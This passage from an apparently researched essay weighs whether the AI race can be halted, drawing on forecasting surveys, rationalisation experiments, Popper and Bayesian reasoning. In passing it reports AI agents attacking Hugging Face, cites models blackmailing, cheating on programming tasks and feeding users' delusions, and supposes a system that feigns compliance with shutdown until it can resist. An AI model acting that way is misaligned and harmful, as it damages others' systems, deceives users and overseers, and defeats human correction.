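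If they are right, failing to halt frontier training would be much less serious, because people would still have time to prepare for what the models do. Their argument is stronger for harms that depend on businesses and governments adopting AI than for attacks by AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for any institution to change. Better defences would also help against such attacks, but a defender with weak systems may have little time to improve them. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore disagree with Lifland about whether stronger AI will soon be able to do great damage without much human help, rather than about China or chips.

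### Forecasts of a pause and public opinion

Participants in the 2023 experiment also forecast whether an enforced international agreement would stop AI research and development for at least six months before 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 5% chance and the median sceptic 3%, although the two groups disagreed greatly about how dangerous AI is.

They differed about how much lower the risk of existential catastrophe would be if such a pause happened. The median concerned participant would put it at 9% with a pause and about 22% without one. For the median sceptic the figures were 0.09% and 0.10%. These differences aren't estimates of the effect of the pause itself, because governments that enforced one would probably also be taking other precautions, or have been frightened by something.

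The concerned group was much more optimistic than the sceptics about ordinary regulation. It gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI systems, while the sceptics gave 10%. However, participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these questions, and they answered three years before company leaders began calling for a slowdown. The rough calculation in which those calls raised a 10% estimate to 17% would raise the concerned group's 5% to about 9%. The AI Futures Project's range for its plan is similar, at 5% to 20%, but it covers a different agreement and has no 2030 deadline.

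The public is more willing to stop AI development than these forecasts might suggest. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute has an interest in this result, and people can agree with such a statement without caring enough to vote on it. The question was also about what developers should do, so someone who wants AI stopped could still believe that nobody will stop it.

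## Motives and temperament in verdicts on whether AI can be stopped

People who know the same facts and arguments may still disagree because they want different things to be true. In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a particular conclusion biases their thinking, usually without their noticing. Each side accuses the other of it. As Fisher and Severini recount, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that people who warn about AI are "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". By opportunists he meant chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out new competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the industry, have argued that optimism about AI rests less on science than on a political ideology.

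Psychologists have not settled which side is more biased. But they have studied how people's wishes change once an outcome looks certain.

### Outcomes that look certain

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people in California in the week before the November 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of five expert forecasts, which ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans rated each candidate more highly when he seemed more likely to win. Democrats did the same for Gore, but the effect for Bush was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no clear change.

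A forecast that someone will win also suggests that he is popular, which might explain the result. So the researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Students disliked a very large increase less when it seemed more likely, and liked a very large cut less when it seemed less likely. Likelihood made no clear difference to their opinion of very small changes.

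Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found the opposite reaction when a restriction was not certain to take effect. They had 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group also read that a law lowering the limits would definitely take effect. Another read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, the first group was more favourable to lower limits and the second was less favourable. Both effects came from students who drove often.

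In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using mobile phones while driving. Those who thought the ban was certain cared less about using a phone at the wheel, and those who thought officials might still reject it cared more, even when the chance of rejection was small. Other participants, who read the same material about India, showed neither reaction. This suggests people were adjusting to a restriction they would have to live with, not just taking the law as a sign that the ban was sensible. "I'm better off if I just give up," Laurin said of restrictions nobody can change, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*.

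Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on plastic water bottle sales began were more favourable to it than those surveyed just before. Laurin also surveyed 248 Ontario smokers about a ban covering parks and restaurant patios. After it began, they reported having smoked less in those places than they had said earlier. In a third study, 621 Americans rated Donald Trump's presidency more favourably just after his 2017 inauguration than before it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate.

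### How solid these findings are

The early experiments were small. The speed-limit study had about 25 students in each group, and its two main results had p-values of 0.04 and 0.06. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Small studies with results this close to 0.05 often fail to replicate, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2002 or 2012 experiments. Laurin registered the design and analysis in advance for only one of the three 2018 studies, the one about Trump.

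Newer and much larger research supports part of the theory. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (2025) combined survey data from 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on another 4,629. People resisted policies such as car bans and vaccination mandates more when governments were planning them than when they were in force. Unlike the theory, the paper attributes the extra resistance to people's focus, before a policy starts, on what they will personally lose. It doesn't show that a confident forecast alone makes people like an outcome.

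There is evidence on the other side too. Kay and colleagues drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. The largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat one of that theory's standard experiments failed, as *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses. *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith* (Dolan, 2022) reported that after the 2020 US election, Republicans became less likely to consider the result legitimate as evidence of Joe Biden's victory accumulated. Perhaps they didn't feel stuck with the result because they still hoped to overturn it. But if researchers can tell only afterwards whether people felt stuck, the theory doesn't predict much.

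### What they predict about AI

If the findings hold, people who become convinced that nobody can stop AI should come to view it more favorably, while people who think AI is likely but avoidable should object to it more strongly. Musk's decision to be "fatalistic and look on the bright side" fits the first prediction, and the campaigners who see a narrow chance of a pause fit the second, but both cases have many other possible explanations.

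The experiments changed how certain an outcome looked and then measured how much people wanted it, so they can't show wishful thinking, in which people who want AI convince themselves that it is unstoppable. Earlier research that Kay and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.51 between preferring a candidate and expecting him to win in the 1980 presidential election. That correlation doesn't show whether the preference produced the expectation or the reverse. Amodei thinks a pause is both infeasible and undesirable, and either judgement may have influenced the other, or he may have reached them separately.

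Speed limits and tuition fees are also far less serious than extinction. Laurin and colleagues suspected that people would not rationalise a restriction they found abhorrent, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages. Someone who expects AI to kill their children is unlikely to rationalise that prospect.

The same research is somewhat encouraging for people who want a halt. If opposition to a policy peaks before the policy starts, polls and lobbying during the debate over a pause would overstate how much resistance governments would face later. Opposition seems more likely to fade among the public than among AI companies, which would keep losing money for as long as the pause lasted.

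Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tells some people AI is certain to surpass humans, tells others it probably will, and compares their attitudes with those of a control group. The nearest work is on how to talk about AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to distinguish AI from human thinking, because doing so reduces fatalism and fear. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that in one of the tests behind this research, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed, but this doesn't mean they changed their minds about whether anyone can stop it.

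In two surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, those who believed that climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to address it. Because these studies weren't experiments, they can't rule out that people who didn't want to pay adopted fatalism as an excuse. The results still give some support to PauseAI's complaint that believing a pause is impossible helps make it impossible.

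### Temperament

In 2023, around the time Geoffrey Hinton left Google over his fears about AI, he thought optimists and pessimists differed in disposition and mood, not on technical questions, according to Fisher and Severini. They report him saying that he worried because he was "mildly depressed". The remark was partly a joke, and in the same interview he suggested that mildly depressed people usually get the odds about right. Psychologists call that idea depressive realism, and the evidence for it is weak.

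Personality seems to have some connection with attitudes to AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes an online study in which people who were more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely tended to think better of AI's large-scale impact, as did people more familiar with technology. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, studied 159 people to see how fear of AI surpassing humans relates to attitudes towards AI today. With a sample that small, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.16 either way, so it is hard to tell a weak link from none.

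Links between personality and opinion are usually modest, so even a real one would leave most of the disagreement unexplained. These studies also measure how people feel about AI, not whether they think anyone can stop it. Kokotajlo is gloomy about the danger but still campaigns for a slowdown, while Barnett and his co-authors are cheerful about AI and think prevention is hopeless. In the 2023 forecasting experiment, the worried participants gave a pause a slightly higher chance than the sceptics did, whereas they should have been much more pessimistic about it if a generally gloomy outlook decided both questions.

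People may also avoid the subject because it is unpleasant. *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, by the European think tank CFG, reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. CFG lists reluctance to think about death among the barriers. A simpler explanation for the result is that people find unemployment more believable than extinction.

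### Who gains from calling AI inevitable

AI companies have an obvious interest in people believing that nobody can stop AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this belief in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three recurring themes in the testimony, which were that AI is inevitable, that it will bring enormous benefits, and that American companies must lead.

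William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," arguing that anyone can read the published algorithms and send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach argues that the belief that AI can't be stopped makes legislators' work easier, since they don't have to solve problems they consider unavoidable. She also notices that industry witnesses contradicted themselves, treating AI as unstoppable when they discussed limits on it but as fragile enough for heavy regulation to stall when they discussed innovation. Both claims could be true if regulation in one country would only move development abroad, but a witness who switches between them to suit the argument deserves less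 trust.

The study illustrates its themes with selected quotations but doesn't count how often witnesses called AI inevitable or how often anyone disagreed. Leach concedes that Altman never said outright that AI was inevitable, and she infers the assumption from the choices he described. She also overstates her case when she writes that neither he nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Altman proposed in his testimony that a new agency license the most capable models, and Blumenthal later backed a licensing plan with Senator Josh Hawley.

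People outside the industry also spoke of irresistible forces. Russell, who wants AI stopped until it is safe, told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called this sum "a huge magnet" pulling people forward.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, makes a similar case from two 2024 essays, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Barkett finds that each essay presents AGI as the next stage of history and its author's company as necessary for a good outcome, without mentioning competitors or revenue. Altman, for example, moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to a "path to the Intelligence Age", as though the destination existed before anyone chose it. Because the two companies are rivals with good reason to sound different, Barkett concludes that their similar rhetoric comes at least partly from the position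 they share.

The evidence is better for Altman than for Amodei. The passage that Barkett quotes as Amodei's plainest claim about the direction of history is about democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei hedges it with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Altman qualifies his sentence too, writing that the path is paved partly with "human will". Two essays by heads of AI companies can't show that running such a company produces this rhetoric without a comparison with people who don't run one. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer who had no AI company to promote, declared the singularity inevitable in 1983, as Fisher and Severini recount. Ten years later he added that the prize was so great that people would stop at nothing to get there first.

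Barkett also acknowledges that the study provides no evidence on whether readers believed the essays. It can therefore support a suspicion about why executives write as they do, but not a claim that they have persuaded the public to give up.

Mechanize's essay arguing that the future of AI is already written ends with a job advertisement, which shows the company's interest in the argument. An engineer who feels uneasy about automating everyone's work may feel better after reading that somebody will do it anyway. The founders may fully believe the argument, and may have started the company because they believed it.

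Calling AI unstoppable can also be convenient for people with no money in it. *Overly convenient clusters*, a post about the fable of the fox and the grapes, warns of the temptation to decide that a difficult option was never available. The fox might have reached the grapes with a ladder, but deciding that he couldn't spares him the effort and the embarrassment of failing. A politician who dreads a fight with the technology industry, or a researcher who doesn't want to give up a good salary, has a similar reason to decide that a pause is impossible.

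### Who gains from saying it can be stopped

Some people who want a pause also work on the issue for a living. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, has more than 20 full-time staff. Leach, who mainly criticises the industry, cites a Politico report on the institute's $665 million in cryptocurrency. That would cover about six days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But a salary can bias employees of small organisations as well as large ones.

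Campaign groups also raise money by saying action can work. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that with enough funding they could organise the public in time, which is both a forecast and an appeal to donors. If they decided a pause was hopeless, they would have to tell their supporters so or find another cause.

Money is probably not the strongest influence on most people who give these verdicts. Many people in AI safety have friends, colleagues and a reputation in the same small community, and would suffer socially if they concluded that the danger was slight or the campaign futile. The wish to feel useful may matter even more. Someone who believes AI is likely to kill their family has a strong reason to hope they can do something about it. People who lose that hope tend to leave, so those still campaigning will sound confident whatever the real chances are.

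### When a motive should lower trust

A speaker's motive doesn't affect whether an argument's premises are true or its conclusion follows, so it can't refute the argument. Dally was right that nobody can recall published algorithms, even though he works for Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. But his point doesn't show that nobody can stop future frontier models, because training those takes thousands of chips that governments can count.

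Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something, such as what a rival government would really accept. How much that word should count depends on how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a halt is infeasible and then hears one of the statements below. The percentages are invented.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if a halt is infeasible | Chance of hearing it if a halt is feasible | Listener's new probability that a halt is infeasible |
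|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested analyst calls a halt infeasible | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The head of an AI company calls it infeasible | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| The head of an AI company calls it feasible | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| A pause campaigner calls it feasible | 80% | 99% | 45% |
| A pause campaigner calls it infeasible | 20% | 1% | 95% |

An admission against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence than a statement listeners could have predicted. So da Rui and Fournes are more believable when they report that their largest protest drew 300 people than when they predict success. Similarly, if ten company heads all call a pause impossible, that is much weaker evidence than the same claim from ten independent analysts, because the company heads share a motive for saying so.

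A speaker's interest is often hard to identify. When OpenAI's chief scientist called for restraint in September 2026, he seemed to be speaking against his employer's interest. Andreessen would reply that the leading companies gain from rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics can therefore accuse an executive of greed both for claiming that nobody can stop AI, which discourages regulation, and for asking for regulation. If they would make the accusation in either case, it doesn't help settle whether AI can be stopped.

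Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to dismiss. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Coxon left Anthropic. This is good evidence that they meant what they said about the danger, but neither man was in a position to know whether the United States and China could agree to stop.

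## Whether any observation could settle the dispute

Some claims about whether anyone can stop AI would fit almost any outcome, so waiting to see who was right might not settle the dispute. If governments have not halted AI by 2035, someone who thinks a halt is possible can say they never seriously tried. Someone who calls AGI inevitable can likewise say it is still coming if nobody has built it by 2060.

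### Predictions and prophecies

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he admired Einstein's theory of relativity because it made a risky prediction. It implied that massive objects bend light, which seemed highly improbable on the older physics, and astronomers could have refuted it in 1919 by finding that they don't. Popper thought that psychoanalysts, by contrast, could explain any human behaviour, so nothing anyone did could count against their theories. He wanted people to agree in advance which observations would refute a theory, so that they couldn't adjust it each time a prediction failed, as he thought Marxists had done.

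A single halt would refute the claim that nobody can ever halt the AI race, but no number of failed attempts would prove it, because a later one could succeed. Building AGI would prove the claim that someone will build it eventually, but a century without AGI would not refute that claim, because it has no deadline.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to foretell the future. He distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because they know the laws of motion and because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repetitive.

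Popper also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Ray Kurzweil treats the exponential growth of technology as a law and calls the singularity humanity's "destiny". According to Fisher and Severini, the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has accused him of unscientific historicism. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's main critic, expects the same growth to level off in an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the growth will take to level off.

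It is hard to tell exponential growth from an S-curve using early data. On the standard S-curve, the shortfall from exponential growth equals the share of the ceiling reached, so a technology at 2% of its ceiling is only 2% below the exponential curve. At half of its ceiling, the gap is 50% and easy to see.

Popper's main argument was that nobody can scientifically predict a history that depends on future discoveries, because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. In his preface, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he limited this argument to events "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". He accepted that other social predictions were possible. Economists, for example, can test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

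Building AGI is such an event. Vernor Vinge made what Popper would have called a prophecy in 1983, when he declared the singularity inevitable but wrote that the technical process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" and that this was "not important".

But Popper's argument is too strong if it means that nobody can foresee a discovery. People can't know what a discovery will consist of before someone makes it, but they may have good reason to expect that someone will. The experts who forecast in 2022 that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad got the date wrong by five years and couldn't have described the system that would do it, but they were right that it would happen. Sandberg (2021) also discussed where Popper's critique goes too far and how researchers can study the distant future in a falsifiable way, in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl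 Popper Society.

Falsifiability has critics. Astronomers once used Newton's physics to work out where an unseen planet must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Imre Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or asteroids hiding the planet, long before they gave up on Newton. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) objects that Marx and Max Weber had important insights, and that calling them unfalsifiable doesn't refute them, but it considers Popper's critique of historicism even more useful now than in 1957.

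That judgement applies to the argument about AI. Calling a claim unfalsifiable doesn't show that it is false. It is more useful to ask what would have to happen, and by when, for its proponents to give it up.

### Testing the four claims

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build AGI whatever anyone decides | Nothing, unless the claim has a deadline | AGI arriving in spite of a serious worldwide ban |
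| Nobody can halt or slow the race in time | A verified halt that lasts for years | Nothing completely, though failed attempts would support it |
| Catastrophe will follow under every course still open | People living safely alongside superintelligence for decades | Nothing completely, because a catastrophe might have been avoidable |
| People have already lost control of AI | Developers shutting down every leading system | A system that keeps running when its developers try to stop it |

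The inevitability claim is the hardest to refute. Barnett and colleagues write that bans "only delay the inevitable", so even a ban that held for 50 years would be consistent with their view. The arrival of AGI would not fully confirm it either. If someone builds AGI in 2029 and nobody has tried to prevent it, that would not show that people would have built it whatever anyone decided. A version that evidence could refute is that someone will build AGI by 2045 even if the United States and China both ban it.

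One verified halt would refute the claim that nobody can stop the race, but people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a halt. Suppose the United States and China stopped all training runs above 10²⁵ operations for 18 months and then resumed. A campaigner and a sceptic would disagree about whether that was a halt or a brief delay. The astronomers in Lakatos's example could similarly explain away the failure to find a predicted planet. The campaigner and the sceptic could avoid their dispute by agreeing now on a minimum length, a compute limit and which countries must take part.

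The claim that an AI catastrophe is already unavoidable could be true without anyone being able to show it. If AI killed everyone in 2031, that would be consistent with the claim, but equally consistent with a treaty having been able to prevent it if countries had signed one. A long halt in AI development wouldn't refute the claim either, because the catastrophe might come when the halt ended.

Developers could test the claim that control is already lost now, by switching off their systems and checking that no copies are still running. OpenAI passed a small version of this test in July, when it shut down the agent that had attacked Hugging Face. Someone convinced that control is gone could answer that a clever enough system would let itself be switched off until it could resist. That is possible, but if they give this answer to every successful shutdown, their claim can no longer be tested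 by observation.

### What a failure to halt would show

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the race is unstoppable. If it is, the chance that governments reach no binding agreement to halt by the end of 2028 is 99%. If it can be stopped, the chance is 80%, because agreements take time and governments may not try. These figures are invented, but the reasoning follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

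In a hypothetical set of 2,000 possible worlds, the race is unstoppable in half. By the end of 2028, there is no agreement in 990 of the unstoppable worlds and 800 of the others. If there is no agreement, the chance of being in an unstoppable world is therefore 990 out of 1,790, or about 55%, which is only five points higher than before the two years of failure.

A verified halt would have a far larger effect. Suppose the chance of seeing one is 10% if the race can be stopped and 0.1% if it can't, where the 0.1% allows for inspectors being fooled. A halt would then be 100 times as likely in a stoppable race, so seeing one would lower the estimated probability that the race is unstoppable from 50% to about 1%.

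| What happens by the end of 2028 | Chance if the race is unstoppable | Chance if it isn't | New estimate that it is unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding agreement | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| A binding agreement, kept or not | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| A verified halt | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

The lopsidedness doesn't make the test unfair, because the small rise is much more likely than the large fall.

If each further two years without an agreement had the same effect, it would take more than 20 years to raise the estimate to 90%. Even that is too short, because the same obstacles would probably cause each failure, making later failures weaker evidence. Someone who thinks a halt is possible but very unlikely would learn almost nothing by waiting. If they put the chance of no agreement at 97% even in a world where the race can be stopped, seeing no agreement would raise their estimate from 50% to 50.5%.

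A serious attempt at a halt that failed would be much better evidence. Suppose the United States and China spend a year negotiating a halt, including terms for inspection, and such talks fail 99% of the time if the race is unstoppable and 40% of the time if it isn't. One failure would then raise the estimated probability that the race is unstoppable from 50% to 71%, and three would raise it to 94% if each counted as separate evidence. Nobody has made such an attempt, so the years since 2023 provide little evidence of how one would end.

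Popper's distinction is most useful here. Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese won't pause", and he offered this as a reason why America can't pause. That makes it a conditional prediction about what China would do if America were ready to stop. The US government could test it by making an offer. If China turned down a fair offer with inspections on both sides, Bessent's argument would be much stronger, though he would have to allow that the refusal might be a bargaining tactic. The company heads who have said they would stop if everyone else did have also made a conditional prediction, which governments could test too.

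### Beliefs that change the outcome

A forecast about people, unlike one about the Moon, can change what they do. The sociologist Merton (1948) illustrates this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, it fails. Merton calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The person who started the rumour can then cite the bank's failure as proof that the rumour was true from the start.

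Merton also gives the example of two countries whose leaders believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms in defence, the other takes this as preparation to attack, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Fisher and Severini's view of AGI has the same structure, since they think it would become inevitable largely because powerful competitors believed it was. A stag hunt also has this structure, because a country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race as well.

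It is hard to show that a prophecy is fulfilling itself. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions. Changing the belief must change the outcome, and at least some of the people involved must fail to realise that their own belief is producing it. He doubts that one of Merton's best-known cases meets the first condition. Merton argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a proper education because they thought them less intelligent, and then took the results as proof. Biggs suspects the belief was more an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have given Black Americans access to better schooling.

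The same doubt applies to AI. If a company is racing because it expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and calls AGI inevitable to feel better about it, persuading its executives that AGI is avoidable would change little. Changing a belief about a rival's determination is more likely to matter. A government that races only because it thinks the other side will never stop would have a reason to stop if it learned otherwise.

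Researchers can test some self-fulfilling beliefs by experiment. For example, they can tell patients that an injection of salt water is morphine and measure how much the pain eases. But nobody can assign beliefs to governments at random, so Biggs suggests looking for cases where a belief later turned out to be false. America's mistaken fear that Germany would get the atomic bomb first is one. It shows that a false belief about a rival can drive a weapons programme, but not how much of the present AI race depends on such beliefs.

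If beliefs do matter, the arrival of AGI will settle even less. Barnett and his co-authors would say it proved them right, and Fisher and Severini could reply that it came because people believed claims like Barnett's. An auditor could have checked the books of Merton's bank and found that it was sound before the rumour, but AI has no comparable record to show whether AGI could have been stopped before people believed it couldn't.

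A prediction can also defeat itself. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, describes how a prediction changes people's beliefs, which leads them to act differently to get what they want. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that fails because people heard it. If warnings about superintelligence led to a treaty and no catastrophe followed, critics would probably cite the peaceful years as proof that the warnings were foolish. Critics have dismissed Kennedy's conditional warning about the spread of nuclear weapons in this way. People who warn about AI can guard against this criticism by stating, as Kennedy did, which precautions they assume nobody will take.

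Merton thought people could stop a self-fulfilling prophecy only by giving up the belief that started it, and he doubted that education campaigns could persuade them to. Bank runs in the United States became rare after the government began insuring deposits in 1934. Depositors no longer needed to trust the bank, because they would get their money back if it failed. Inspections could do something similar for AI, since a government that can check what its rival is doing doesn't have to rely on the rival's good faith.

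### The charge that AI doom is untestable

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific." He asked "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complained that the only answer he got was that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional prediction that is falsifiable in Popper's sense. It would be false if someone built superintelligence and people survived. But if the prediction is true, testing it this way would kill everyone. People can test the theory safely only if it also predicts something about weaker systems.

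*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025 by the founders of Mechanize, argues that a theory about how training shapes AI should have consequences for the systems people already use (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence, but say the pair never make clear predictions in advance and explain each new result afterwards. When chatbots behave well, for instance, the pair's book treats this as weak evidence, because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

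Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing models, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and encouraging users' delusions, as a sign of alien drives. Their critics reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so this behaviour fits a theory of human-like drives better. It is fair to object that the alien-drives theory explains behaviour only afterwards, but the same objection applies to the critics' theory. Human-like drives could produce either kindness or cruelty, so that theory also rules out very little. To learn something from the next model, each side would have to say beforehand what that model will do in a situation where the two theories predict different behaviour.

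On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, one commenter replied that some dangers would show up only in very capable systems, so arguments from logic should be given some weight. The commenter added that when researchers do produce the bad behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Both points are reasonable, but logic can establish only that a danger is possible, and a figure like 95% needs some other kind of evidence.

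The Mechanize founders are, by their own standard, in a weaker position than the people they criticise. Their essay on the future being already written, published seven weeks earlier, gives no date by which its forecast could fail. It does make one testable prediction, that any nation which chooses not to adopt AI "will quickly fall far behind". To test it, a few countries would have to refuse AI for some years, and economists could then compare their growth with that of their neighbours.

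Andreessen is open to the same objection. He writes that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" and names nothing that would change his mind. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, points out that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he is promising every child a tutor, and as nothing but mathematics and code when he is dismissing the danger. Anyone who can switch between these descriptions is hard to refute. The venture capital firm Point Nine also criticized the essay, though its rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, agrees with all the benefits he lists.

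The 2023 forecasting experiment has since partly answered his question about the danger zone. Worried participants said in advance how far they would change their estimates if evaluators did or didn't find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They committed to only small changes, but anyone can check those commitments in 2030.

### What would show that AI can no longer be stopped

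The claim that people can still stop AI, as campaigners usually state it, is as hard to refute as the inevitability claim. "Pausing AI is not impossible" is compatible with anything we might observe next year or the year after, because campaigners can attribute each failure to agree on a pause to a lack of effort, public pressure or money.

Its supporters could fix this by naming events that would make them give up. For example, they might agree to concede if one of these happened:

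- Someone trains a model able to do all AI research on fewer than 1,000 H100s, a group of chips small enough to hide in an office building.
- A developer publishes the weights of such a model, and thousands of people download it.
- An AI attack kills many thousands of people, and two years later neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to negotiate a halt.
- The two governments negotiate seriously over a halt three times and fail each time.

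The events involving chips and published weights would be strong evidence that governments could no longer physically enforce a halt, at least by controlling chips. The political events could show only that a halt was very unlikely, since a government that refuses today may have a different leader in four years. But evidence can lower the estimated chance of a halt to 1%, and a campaigner deciding how to spend the next decade has to consider that chance as well as whether a halt is possible.

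Few if any prominent people on either side have made such a commitment. Da Rui and Fournes list five things a treaty needs, but they set no date by which the absence of these things would count against their position. Anthropic has stated the terms on which it would want a pause, but not what would convince it that those terms will never be met. Kokotajlo comes closer, because his plan to pause at roughly human level and his forecast for 2028 together imply roughly when his preferred option might no longer be available. On the other side, Musk has given dates for AGI and moved them when they passed.

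Betting forces people to be specific. A commenter on the Mechanize essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon, or against what people expect to follow from it. Someone who expects extinction has little reason to bet on it, because they could never collect the winnings. A bet on whether the United States and China will have signed a binding agreement by the end of 2028 would avoid that problem, and the odds each person accepted would show how likely they think an agreement is.
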